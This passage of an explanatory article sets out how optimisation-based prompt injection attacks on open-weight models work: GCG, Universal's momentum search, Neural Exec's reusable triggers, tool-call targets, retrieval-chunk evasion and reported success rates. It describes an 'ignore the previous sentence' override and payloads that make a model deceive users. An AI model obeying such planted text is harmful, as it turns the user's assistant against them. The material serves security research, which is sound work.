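# Optimisation-Based Prompt Injection Attacks on Open-Weight Language Models

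## What is a prompt injection, and what does it mean to search for one?

A prompt injection is text, planted in material that a language model reads, that makes the model drop its user's task and follow the planted instruction. The text can sit in a web page, an email, a CV or a shared document. People wrote the first prompt injections by hand. Since 2024, researchers have also used programs to search for them. Such a program tries many strings, measures how close each one comes to making the model follow the instruction, and builds on the closest. Open-weight models, whose internal numbers (weights) anyone can download, are especially suited to this search because the program can measure even small effects of a change in wording.

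Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about a ferry service, and the page contains an instruction, addressed to any reader, to print the word "marigold". The assistant should summarise the page, and a thorough summary may mention the instruction. The attack succeeds if the assistant prints "marigold" instead of summarising the page.

### One sequence of tokens

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model takes in a sequence of them. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes how the model then generates text. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, written P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again to get the token after that.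 The model computes these probabilities using its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use.

The ferry page and the user's request have to enter this machinery together, and the application does the joining. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the attack method Universal, write the ordinary prompt as I ⊕ D. Here I is the instruction ("summarise this page"), D is the outside data (the text of the page), and ⊕ means that the application concatenates the two, either directly or inside a conversation format. Normally the model returns a benign response, the summary:

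LM(I ⊕ D) = Rᴮ

The attacker adds a string S to the data and wants a different response, the target:

LM(I ⊕ D ⊕ S) = Rᵀ

In the example, S is the planted line and Rᵀ is "marigold". When the model starts computing, S is just more tokens in the same sequence as the user's request.

Chat products label each message with a role, such as system, user or tool, but the model does not receive them as separate messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running models, explains that software converts the labelled messages into a single token sequence, often with control tokens that mark whose turn it is. Chat training does not change the model's basic operation, which, according to the guide, is to continue a sequence of tokens.

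Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a user name, and a careless program pastes it into its own command. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it can never run the data as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for something like this for language models, with one parameter for the instruction and others for blocks of data. In an April 2023 update, he called that extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. David C gave the same diagnosis for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* says that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", and that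 prompt injection may therefore never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for distinguishing instructions from data. Putting instructions in the system prompt and data in the user prompt was not an adequate substitute. The paper also tried prompt engineering, prompt optimisation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but none produced a model that separated instructions from data reliably and remained useful.

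Role markers do provide a boundary of a sort, since developers intend them to carry authority, but the model has to learn it from examples and nothing enforces it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well this boundary is represented inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise the role from the model's internal state. Because only the tags differed, the classifiers could not learn to identify roles from the words. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the classifiers gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags.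 In this conversation, the style of the text affected the measured role more than the tags did, and the paper reports similar results for other models and roles. It also reports that, across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

A language model doesn't have to work this way either. Standard models represent a token by the same embedding (a list of numbers that stands for the token inside the model) whether it occurs in an instruction or in data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the embeddings of the data, so "print" in the ferry page would have a different embedding from "print" in the user's request. Its models separated instructions from data better than ordinary ones did, even without dedicated safety training. This falls short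 of the guarantee a parameterised query gives, but it suggests that the boundary is missing because of how developers currently build these models.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The ferry page is a case of indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in something they control that the assistant will read. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the model's input. Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) draw this distinction in *Neural Exec*. Like Liu and colleagues, they concentrate on indirect injection, although their triggers also work when typed in directly. The cyber security centre's example of an indirect injection is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

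People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes them by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the intentions of the model's designer, usually to obtain content that could harm the public. In a prompt injection, a third party tries to get round the user's intentions and harms the user, for example by leaking private data, deleting files or sending an email the user never meant to send.

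The payload of an injection, meaning the instruction the attacker wants carried out, may therefore be something users routinely ask an assistant to do, such as sending an email or deleting a file, or something even more innocent, such as printing "marigold". Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little against these payloads, because the only thing wrong with them is where they came from.

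The categories overlap somewhat in practice. Ye and colleagues, for instance, count a jailbreak as a prompt injection when it imitates a more privileged role, such as the system prompt. But the difference matters a good deal when designing a search. An attacker writing a jailbreak normally knows the whole input. Liu and colleagues point out that with an injection, the attacker usually knows neither what the user will ask nor what other text will surround the planted string. A useful injection has to work whether a visitor wants a summary of the ferry page or only the fares, and even if the visitor has already had a long conversation with the assistant.

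### From hand-written lines to automated search

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples he had written for GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. He asked it to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore the request and give a fixed phrase as the translation. GPT-3 gave the phrase. Goodside then warned the model in his prompt that the text might contain tricks and told it not to listen to them, but it still printed the phrase. The next day Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. Within days, people were using the same technique on a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which automatically answered any post that mentioned remote work. One of them got it to reveal its original instructions.

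Perez and Ribeiro made the first formal study later that year. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), they tried attacks on 35 application scenarios and divided the attacker's aims into goal hijacking, where the model prints a target phrase instead of performing its task, and prompt leaking, where it outputs its instructions. The ferry page is a simple example of goal hijacking.

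All of this assumed that the attacker typed the prompt directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for*, which introduced indirect prompt injection. They tested it on real products and on applications they had built. The Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser could read whatever page the user had open, and they found that instructions on that page could steer it even when the user could not see them. They noted that attacks on machine-learning systems usually take powerful algorithms, whereas this one took little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model. Automated search may have arrived late partly because a sentence in plain English was often enough.

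Liu and colleagues, however, list weaknesses of injections written by hand as plain sentences. An injection that works for one instruction and document often fails when either changes. Writing injections this way is slow, which limits how many cases anyone can test. And a defence that works against well-known injections may look strong only because nobody has written one with that defence in mind.

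In 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for jailbreak text one token at a time. In March 2024, both Universal and Neural Exec applied this kind of search to prompt injection. Later methods train a second model to write the attacks, or evolve them from earlier attempts. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a recent example, uses an attacker model with 1.5 billion weights, but it describes the field as still relying heavily on hand-crafted prompts and on human red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it.

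### The search as a loop

Pasquini and colleagues split the planted text into the payload and the trigger, which is the part a search varies. In the ferry example, the payload is the request to print "marigold". The trigger is the text around or beside the payload that makes the model treat it as an instruction rather than as more text about ferries. By their definition, an ideal trigger would make the model's output for the whole prompt the same as its output for the payload alone, for any payload and any prompt. No real trigger achieves this in every case, so researchers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met. If the model prints "marigold" for 40 out of 100 requests about the ferry page, the ASR is 40%. Studies differ in what they count as success. For example, one might count a proper summary with "marigold" at the end, while another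 might not. Two ASRs are therefore comparable only if their definitions of success match.

A search also needs a way to learn from failed attempts, and the feedback available depends on the searcher's access to the model. One form of feedback is a gradient, a set of numbers showing how a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower some quantity, such as the probability of "marigold". Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. Someone with white-box access has the weights, so they can compute gradients and see the model's internal states and output probabilities. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with token probabilities.

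Nasr and colleagues describe the searches as a loop with four steps: propose candidates, score them, select the promising ones, and update the method that produces the next candidates. Their description also covers human attackers. Goodside carried out this loop by hand, trying a line, reading the output and rewording the line.

In gradient-based methods, the program might start with a row of arbitrary tokens next to the payload. It computes the gradient and uses it to shortlist replacement tokens that should make "marigold" more probable. These are only estimates, because a gradient describes very small changes and swapping one token for another is a larger one, so the program runs the model on the candidates to score them. It then replaces the old string with the best candidate and repeats the process. By Nasr and colleagues' figures for GCG, a trigger of only 20 tokens takes 256,000 queries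 (500 steps with 512 queries each).

In reinforcement learning, a second language model, the attacker model, proposes candidate injections. Each candidate receives a reward, which is its score, based on how the target model behaves. The update then changes the attacker model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write text like the candidates that received high rewards. Nasr and colleagues and *Learning to Inject* both do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each sample against others from the same group. This method produces a trained attacker model as well as the injections themselves.

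Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, varies them to produce new ones, scores the new ones, and keeps the better ones as parents for the next round. The variations can be random edits, but Nasr and colleagues have a language model suggest them after showing it some earlier attempts and how well they worked. The search changes only the population and leaves all model weights fixed. Like reinforcement learning, it can run without the target's gradients, so black-box access is enough.

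Universal and Neural Exec both belong to the gradient family. As published, neither uses reinforcement learning or an evolution strategy (a kind of evolutionary search that makes random numerical changes and moves towards those that score better), and both assume white-box access to the model they search on.

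## What quantity does the search try to improve?

Universal and Neural Exec score each string by how probable it makes a target sequence, which is text the model would print if the attack worked. Most of the strings a search tries will fail, and this score shows which of them came closer to working, whereas a record of success or failure would not. Suppose a planted string raises the probability of "marigold" from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model will still summarise the ferry page, but the search keeps the string because it is an improvement. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for injections in long inputs, likewise describes optimisation-based attacks as measuring the gap between the model's output and the one the attacker wants.

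### The probability of a target sequence

A word like "marigold" may be several tokens long. Say the software cuts it into "mar", "ig" and "old". The probability of the whole word is then the probability of "mar", times the probability of "ig" given that "mar" came before it, times the probability of "old" given both. For a target Rᵀ made of tokens r₁, …, rₗ, with I the user's instruction, D the data and S the planted string as before, Liu and colleagues use the same product:

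P(Rᵀ | I, D, S) = P(r₁ | I, D, S) × P(r₂ | I, D, S, r₁) × … × P(rₗ | I, D, S, r₁, …, rₗ₋₁)

If the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36. Products like this shrink quickly (twenty tokens at 0.5 each come to less than one in a million), so the search works with the negative logarithm instead:

J = −log P(Rᵀ | I, D, S)

This is the loss, which the search tries to reduce. It is zero if the model is certain to print the target and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token contributes separately. With natural logarithms, the three tokens contribute 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, which gives a loss of 1.02.

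That is the loss for one request and one page. An attacker who plants text on the ferry page doesn't know what visitors will ask, so Universal adds up the loss over N training instructions and M pieces of training data, and looks for the single string S that makes the total smallest:

minimise over S: Σₙ Σₘ J(S, Iₙ, Dₘ)

Adding up logarithms penalises a string heavily for any training case in which the target is nearly impossible, which suits an attacker who can't predict the user's request. For example, suppose string A gives "marigold" a probability of 82% when the user wants a summary but only 0.25% when she wants the fares, while string B gives it 37% in both cases. A has the higher average probability, 41%, but its two losses add up to about 6.2 and B's to about 2.0, so the search ranks B higher.

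### Universal's static, semi-dynamic and dynamic objectives

The attacker must still choose a target. Earlier studies had used goals such as making the model print a phrase, reveal its instructions or do a different task. Liu and colleagues sort these into three objectives and give a format for turning each one into a target sequence. Their examples are mostly harmful, but the formats work just as well for harmless content.

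With a static objective, the attacker wants the same response whatever the user asks and whatever the page contains. The target is "marigold" followed by the stop token, which ends a response. If the target left out the stop token, the model could print "marigold", carry on with a full summary, and still have a low loss.

With a semi-dynamic objective, the attacker tries to make the model output fixed content and then answer the user. The target might be "Marigold. My response to 'summarise this page' is:". The target ends at the colon, and the attacker relies on the model to continue with the summary. Liu and colleagues treat prompt leaking as a variant whose target is a sentence stating the previous instruction.

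With a dynamic objective, the attacker's content has to be part of an answer that fits the user's request. A harmless example of a target is "Your request to summarise this page is really a question about marigolds, and that is because". The final words prompt the model to make up a reason. Liu and colleagues consider this objective the most dangerous of the three because a response that stays on the user's subject is harder to recognise as an attack.

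The semi-dynamic and dynamic targets quote the user's instruction, so they change from one training case to the next. The attacker can write them because he chooses the training instructions. In a real attack, he plants only S, and the model has to quote the user's instruction from its input.

These two formats also use a trick from jailbreaking, where attackers optimised for an opening such as "Sure, here is how to" and let the model continue. Each word the model generates depends partly on what it has already written, so a response that opens as the attacker wants tends to continue that way. The loss therefore needs to cover only the opening, whereas with a static target it covers the whole response. The loss does not measure success directly under any of the three objectives. When Liu and colleagues test a finished string, they check the response for an exact phrase or a keyword, and for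 the semi-dynamic and dynamic objectives they also ask GPT-4 whether the response is relevant to the user's request.

### Neural Exec's objective

In Universal, the attacker chooses the goal before the search begins. The sum runs over instructions and data but not over goals, so the resulting string is universal across users' requests and the data they have open, but it produces only "marigold". To get "geranium", the attacker has to run the search again.

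Neural Exec keeps the payload separate from the trigger. Pasquini and colleagues write α for a payload and Υ(α) for the payload with the trigger placed around it. Σ stands for the rest of the prompt, and G for the output that the model generates. Their ideal trigger, which makes the model respond as if to the payload alone, achieves what they call execution. For every payload and every prompt,

G(Σ(Υ(α))) ≡ G(α)

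The right side of the formula represents the model receiving the payload alone, as if a user had typed it, while the left side represents the model receiving it inside someone else's web page, below someone else's request. Pasquini and colleagues compare execution to the exec call in an operating system, which replaces the running program with another. The symbol ≡ is looser than an equals sign because different wordings can carry out the same instruction equally well.

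A search can't use this definition as it stands, since outputs either match or they don't. Pasquini and colleagues replace it with a probability. They take the model's answer to the bare payload, G(α), as the target sequence, and look for the trigger that makes this answer most probable when the payload is buried in a prompt:

maximise over Υ: E[ P( G(α) | Σ(g ← Υ(α)) ) ]

The letter g stands for the guide-text, ordinary-looking text on the attacker's page, and the arrow means the program inserts the trigger and payload somewhere inside it. E is the average over payloads, prompts and guide-texts. The formula averages probabilities, but in practice the program adds up log-probabilities, as Universal does. The two measures can rank candidates differently, as they did with strings A and B.

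Because the payload changes throughout the search, a trigger does well only if it makes the model act on whatever instruction sits inside it, rather than making one particular answer likely. The attacker can therefore reuse the trigger with a payload that the search never used. Varied training material helps make this possible. The payloads come from a set of about 50,000 instructions used to train Alpaca, an early open chat model, and range from simple questions to writing complex code. The prompts come from about a million possible combinations of tasks and texts. Pasquini and colleagues removed instructions that a model could answer in fewer than 150 characters, reasoning that these would give the search little feedback. That filter would have removed the request to print "marigold", but an attacker could still put it inside the finished trigger.

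The two methods also differ in what should happen to the user's task. In Neural Exec's definition, the payload replaces the task completely. If the model carries out the payload and also summarises the page as the user asked, Neural Exec calls this partial rather than perfect execution, although its tests count both as successes. An attacker with a semi-dynamic objective intends the model to produce the summary as well.

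When choosing between candidate triggers, Neural Exec's search can also add a penalty for how much the planted text changes the embedding of the guide-text around it. An embedding here is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. The penalty is useful because many applications don't pass a whole page to the model. They cut it into chunks and use embeddings to select the ones closest in meaning to the user's question, so an injection that pulls its chunk too far off the subject may never reach the model.

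### Why the first tokens matter most

The loss scores each target token as if the model had already written the ones before it. To compute the probability of "ig", the program places "mar" in front of it, whether or not the model would have written "mar", and for "old" it supplies both earlier tokens. This is called teacher forcing, and it allows the program to score the whole target in one pass. But when the model generates a response for a user, it continues from the tokens it has actually written, which may differ from the target.

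Suppose that "mar" has a probability of 0.40 and "The" has 0.45. Software that picks the most probable token will print "The", and the model will then describe the ferry service. The high probabilities of "ig" and "old" don't help, because they applied only if the response began with "mar". A mistake in the last token would have done much less damage. The mismatch between scoring with the right tokens and generating without them is called exposure bias.

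Pasquini and colleagues reduce its effect by giving more weight to early tokens. They multiply the loss of the token at position j by (length − j)². They call this an exponential decay, though the formula is a square. For a target of three tokens, counting positions from zero, the weights are 9, 4 and 1. (Counting from one would make them 4, 1 and 0, and the last token would drop out.)

| Token | Probability | Plain loss | Weight | Weighted loss |
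|---|---|---|---|---|
| mar | 0.5 | 0.69 | 9 | 6.24 |
| ig | 0.8 | 0.22 | 4 | 0.89 |
| old | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 1.02 | | 7.24 |

Weighting raises the first token's share of the loss from 68% to 86%. This share matters more than the total, since multiplying every weight by ten would change the total without changing which trigger is best. Making the last token completely certain would lower either total by about 0.11. To get the same reduction from the first token, the search would have to raise its probability from 50% to about 56% under the plain loss, but only to about 50.6% under the weighted one. The weighted loss therefore steers the search much more strongly towards improving the opening.

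Neural Exec's targets are usually far longer than three tokens, because of the filter on short answers. In a target of 100 tokens, the first half would carry about 87% of the weight. Pasquini and colleagues observed that the weighting produced more effective triggers.

### When the attacker needs one exact tool call

The discussion so far has judged success by what the model prints. An agent, a model that can also operate software, acts by writing tool calls. If the ferry page contains a request to put "marigold" in the user's calendar on 3 May, the agent has to write something like add_event(title="marigold", date="3 May") for the attack to succeed. If it calls the right tool with the wrong date, the attack fails.

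AgentDojo, a benchmark that many of these studies use, simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a Slack chat. After each run, fixed code inspects the simulated environment to check, for example, whether an event is in the calendar or an email has been sent, and returns yes or no.

*Learning to Inject*, which introduced AutoInject, argues for a new objective because an injection against an agent succeeds only if the agent makes a particular call with the correct arguments. GCG raises the probability that the model opens with an affirmative phrase. This suits a jailbreak, where the attacker mainly needs the model to stop refusing, but an agent that is more willing to comply won't necessarily make the right call. It might answer "Sure, I'll add that" and then pick the wrong day, ask which calendar to use, or make no call at all.

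In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), an agent's apparent willingness to follow an injected instruction was a poor guide to whether it carried out the action. One of the attacks tested, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses a language model as a judge to score how far the agent's first response shows an intention to follow the instruction. Hofer et al. compared the judge's verdicts with AgentDojo's checks. On the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, the judge passed every attack that succeeded, but only 52.3% of the attacks it passed had succeeded. On GPT-5 the figure was 29.4%. Part of this gap arose because the judge was instructed to give high scores for partial progress, so it also passed attacks in which the agent began correctly but failed at a later step.

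Hofer and colleagues found that GCG did worse on Qwen3-4B when they kept the smooth loss but made the exact tool call the target sequence. About 5% of attacks succeeded with the literal call as the target, compared with about 13% for an ordinary sentence like "I will add 'marigold' to your calendar". The gap was smaller for the share of tasks on which at least one of several attempts succeeded, at about 30% against 35%. Hofer and colleagues' explanation is that tool calls take many tokens and their syntax breaks easily. This was a small side experiment on one model, but it complicates AutoInject's argument, since the target that looked more like compliance led to more correct calls. It doesn't refute the argument, because the sentence, unlike a bare "Sure", named the action the attacker wanted.

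Such a target can also lead a search to choose a string that fails over one that works. Suppose a call has 40 tokens and the software always picks the most probable token. One candidate string gives every token in the call a probability of 0.9, so the agent makes the correct call, with a loss of 4.2. A second candidate gives 39 of the tokens a probability of 0.99, but gives the correct digit in the date only 0.3 and a wrong digit 0.6. The agent books the wrong day, but the loss is only 1.6, so the search would choose the second string.

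An attacker can also focus the loss on the part of the output that matters most. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) does this for attacks meant to make an agent choose a particular tool. One term of its loss raises the probability of a whole output that contains the tool's name, and a second term covers only the name. This suits a goal that depends on one short, fixed string, but a call that also needs a correct recipient, date and amount can go wrong in more places.

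AutoInject's main reward is the result of AgentDojo's check, which is 1 if the agent carried out the injected action and 0 if it didn't. This measures what the attacker wants and requires no access to the weights. Unlike the loss, however, it doesn't reflect small improvements. A near miss that gets the agent to add "marigold" to the calendar on 4 May earns 0, the same as a string that leaves the agent reading out the ferry times. Most randomly generated strings fail, so a search may get only zeros for a long time, and AutoInject has to add a second, graded signal to make progress.

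## How do Universal and Neural Exec find their text with gradients?

Universal and Neural Exec both use GCG's gradient shortlist to narrow down which strings to try. With a trigger of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the size of Llama 2's, there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token. Running the model on all of them to make one change would take far too long.

### One step of GCG

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built GCG for jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, but it works for any target sequence. The program represents the token at each position as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The model computes its output from these lists, so the program can calculate the slope of the loss at each entry, or how fast the loss would rise or fall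 if that entry increased slightly.

Call the current token c and a possible replacement v, and write g(c) and g(v) for the slopes at their entries. Replacing c with v lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises the other from 0 to 1. If the slopes stayed constant along the way, the loss would change by

ΔJ ≈ g(v) − g(c)

Since g(c) is the same for every replacement at that position, the program can rank the tokens by g(v) alone and shortlist the k lowest. It does this for every position, and one backward pass through the model computes all 640,000 slopes.

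Next, the program picks a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, makes each one in a separate copy of the string, and runs the model on every copy to get its true loss. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new string, and the program computes a new gradient for the next step. In the main experiments k was 256, so the shortlists for the 20 positions held 5,120 swaps in total, of which the program tested 512 at each step.

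Testing is necessary because the slopes don't stay constant. Suppose the string on the ferry page currently gives "marigold" a loss of 3.00, which is a probability of 5%, and the shortlist for one position contains three tokens:

| Token | Estimated change in loss | Estimated loss | True loss | True probability of "marigold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.90 | 2.10 | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| B | −0.60 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 7.4% |
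| C | −0.20 | 2.80 | 2.95 | 5.2% |

Token A has the best gradient, but putting it into the string raises the loss. The program picks token B, which gives the lowest loss of the three despite its less promising gradient. The estimate for A was wrong because the gradient describes only the beginning of the move from the old token to the new one. A mixture of 99% old token and 1% token A might well lower the loss, but an attacker can't write such a mixture on a web page. The program has to replace the old token completely, and by then the loss may have started to rise.

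GCG is a small modification of AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that picks one token position in advance and tests replacements only there. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions, which made a large difference. Zou and colleagues got Llama-2-7B-chat to print the exact harmful string they wanted for 57% of strings using GCG and 3% using AutoPrompt. On Vicuna-7B, the figures were 88% and 25%.

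### Universal adds momentum

The ferry page needs one string that works for many requests. GCG already had a version for this. It sums the gradients and losses from several prompts and adds a new prompt only once the string works on the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues still expected GCG to converge too slowly and too poorly for prompt injection, so they added momentum, a standard technique for training neural networks.

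At step t, the program computes the gradient Gₜ, summed over the training cases, and adds the gradient from the previous step, multiplied by a weight δ:

Gₜ ← Gₜ + δGₜ₋₁

It then builds the shortlists from this combined gradient and tests candidates as before. A token may have a good slope at one step only because of the tokens around it, and lose it after the next swap. Momentum favours tokens whose slopes have been good over many steps. Liu and colleagues set δ to 1.0. In their pseudocode, Gₜ₋₁ already includes the earlier gradients, so this setting gives every past gradient the same weight as the current one. Many of those gradients were computed for strings the search has since replaced, so it wasn't obvious in advance that this would help.

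The experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model that Meta has since replaced several times. Each planted string was 150 tokens long, and the search ran for 1,000 steps with 256 candidates per step, using only five training samples. The test covered seven tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation, with 200 cases for each, or 1,400 in all. There were 15 goals, five for each objective. These are the average success rates, based on an exact match for the static objective and on a keyword for the other two:

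| Method | Static | Semi-dynamic | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with momentum (Universal) | 81% | 37% | 39% |
| Plain GCG | 79% | 21% | 34% |
| Each of three hand-written injections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When success also required GPT-4 to judge the response relevant to the user's request, Universal's semi-dynamic and dynamic scores fell slightly, to 35% and 34%, while plain GCG's fell to 14% and 29%.

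Momentum seems to have helped most with the semi-dynamic objective. The gains of two and five points on the other objectives are harder to interpret, because the 1,400 cases share a small number of planted strings. If the five goals for an objective count equally, a single string that fails completely can lower that objective's average by 20 points.

Success also varied a lot between tasks. With the static objective, Universal succeeded in 92% of cases on spam detection but only 36% on summarisation, which was not among its training instructions. Yet with the semi-dynamic objective, summarisation had the highest success rate of any task, at 68%. Liu and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

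### Why every hand-written injection scored zero

The three hand-written injections in the table scored zero on every reported task and objective, which is striking because people had been injecting prompts by hand for a year and a half. One simply asked for the attacker's output, another combined several known tricks, and the third used long runs of repeated characters, which had worked well in an online prompt injection game.

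Liu and colleagues attribute this to the goals. Earlier evaluations had mostly asked the model to perform a different but harmless language task. For this test, the researchers had ChatGPT suggest responses and rate their danger out of 10, then chose from those rated 5 or higher. The goals included destructive computer commands and requests for login details. A hand-written injection has to ask for such content in plain language, and Llama-2-7B-chat was trained to refuse harmful requests. The model may therefore have rejected the payload's content without recognising that the instruction came from the wrong place.

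A small experiment supports this reading. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization*, added a plain request to 1,000 ordinary prompts, telling the model to ignore the previous sentence and output a given one. It worked 6.3% of the time when the given sentence was a fake security warning with a fraudulent link, and 39.9% of the time when it was a harmless remark about water. They tried only one sentence of each kind and added the request to the user's prompt rather than to a document. But the request was worded the same way in both cases, so most of the gap presumably comes from what the model was asked to output.

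The scoring may also have contributed. For the static objective, a response had to match the target exactly, so a model that printed "Sure!" before the phrase would have failed. That can't explain the zeros for the other two objectives, which required only a keyword. The comparison was also uneven, since the program had 1,000 steps to adapt each string to this model, while the hand-written injections were fixed. The result shows that optimised strings could make Llama-2-7B-chat print harmful text that these hand-written requests couldn't. It is weak evidence about attackers who only want the model to print "marigold" or an agent to send an ordinary-looking email.

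### Neural Exec's trigger for any payload

Neural Exec's test used ordinary instructions as payloads, and hand-written triggers did not score zero there. The optimised triggers still did much better.

Pasquini and colleagues use a trigger with 15 tokens before the payload and 5 after it. At each step, the program draws a new batch of prompts and payloads, places the current trigger around each payload, and inserts the result at a random point in some ordinary text. It computes the gradient over the whole batch, uses it to shortlist replacements for all 20 positions, and tests candidates on the same batch. Early on, it may replace several tokens at once to speed up the search, and later it replaces one at a time.

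The batch keeps changing, so the loss can fall just because the latest batch was easier. The program therefore also measures the average loss on a fixed set of 100 prompts and payloads, and stops when that average no longer falls. This usually takes 150 to 250 steps. Pasquini and colleagues also excluded some tokens from the search, such as line breaks, unprintable characters and the exact tags of the model's chat format, because they expected applications to filter or alter them.

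Neural Exec made one such trigger for each of four open-weight models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested each trigger on 100 new pairs of prompts and payloads. The average success rate was 91%. It also tested 12 hand-written triggers from earlier papers and blog posts. On every model, the optimised trigger was at least twice as effective as the best hand-written one. As with Universal, these results are from 2024, and newer models have since superseded the ones tested.

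A language model, Mixtral-8x7B, judged whether each output in this test carried out the payload. Pasquini and colleagues wrote its instructions using 20 hand-checked examples, so some of the 91% could be judging error. But the same judge also scored the hand-written triggers, and their success rate was much lower.

The 91% figure is based on only four triggers, but effective triggers don't seem to be rare. Two searches on Mistral-7B that differed only in their random seed, and so in their starting tokens, produced triggers that worked equally well but shared only 5% of their tokens. Starting the search from a hand-written trigger instead of random tokens produced a trigger that was easier to read but performed slightly worse on the model used for the search.

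Placing tokens on both sides of the attacker's instruction also helped in a later study of GCG. Hofer and colleagues used GCG to optimise 30 tokens against an agent running on Qwen3-4B, on tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office workspace. About 14% of attacks succeeded with half the tokens on each side, compared with 8% when all came before the instruction and 3% when all came after it.

### Getting through document retrieval

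The 91% figure applies when the planted text reaches the model in one piece. When an application passes on only selected chunks of a document, an injection can fail because it is split between chunks or because the chunk containing it doesn't seem relevant enough to the user's question to be selected.

Neural Exec's design addresses both problems. The trigger contains no line breaks, where the software splits text when it can, and the search's embedding penalty helps keep the chunk on its subject. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by simulating retrieval 500 times for each trigger and setting. With chunks of 500 characters, a common default, the selected chunks included the complete injection about 80% of the time on average. Hand-written triggers did worse, mainly because the software split them at their line breaks. The embedding penalty made the most difference when chunks were small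 and when the software selected only a few.

This 80% is the share of injections that reached the model, whether or not the model would have followed them. If the two stages were independent, 80% and 91% would give an overall success rate of about 73%, but the paper doesn't measure this. The test also favoured the attacker, because each injection was placed in the paragraph that the user's question was about. Someone planting text on the ferry page would have to guess whether visitors will ask about fares, timetables or dogs.

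Pasquini and colleagues tried the whole process once on a real service. They hid a harmless payload in one author's personal web page and asked HuggingChat, a public chat service that ran open-weight models, who he was. The payload told the model to convince the user that the author didn't exist and to suggest looking for Spiderman instead. The attack worked.

### What the triggers look like

Triggers that start from random tokens look mostly like nonsense, but some patterns recur. Pasquini and colleagues found many fragments of program code, especially unmatched brackets and the marks that begin and end comments. Closing marks tended to come near the start of a trigger and opening marks near the end. Other fragments resembled the tags in the target model's chat format, although the search couldn't use the exact tags.

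Pasquini and colleagues suggest that closing marks are shorthand for saying that the earlier text is over, while opening marks assign whatever follows to a new context. This would make sense for a model trained on both code and prose. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so a model may have learnt to give less weight to the text inside them. The imitation tags fit with later work on role confusion by Ye and colleagues, who found that the style of a passage affected its apparent role more than its tags did. If a rough imitation of a tag can have some of the real tag's effect, the model can't be treating the boundary between instructions and data as a fixed rule, and seems to infer it from whatever cues the text offers.

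This interpretation comes from reading finished triggers, and a fragment can appear in a trigger without contributing to its success. As a partial check, Pasquini and colleagues wrote a new trigger by hand using the patterns they found. It outperformed the older hand-written triggers on all the models they tried. However, they took its central wording from one of their optimised triggers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the code-like marks alone.

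Some fragments may relate more to the payload than to boundaries. In an attack meant to make an agent send an email, one of Hofer and colleagues' GCG strings contained what looked like a piece of code for agreeing to send one. That search had a single fixed goal, whereas Neural Exec's payload keeps changing, so its search is less likely to keep a fragment that helps with only one payload.

### POUGH and the choice of training prompts

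Universal had five training samples, whereas Neural Exec could draw on about a million combinations of prompts. Huang and colleagues examined the choice of training material with a method called POUGH. Their setting is simpler than the ferry page because the attacker adds a string directly to the user's prompt and wants one fixed response, as in Universal's static objective.

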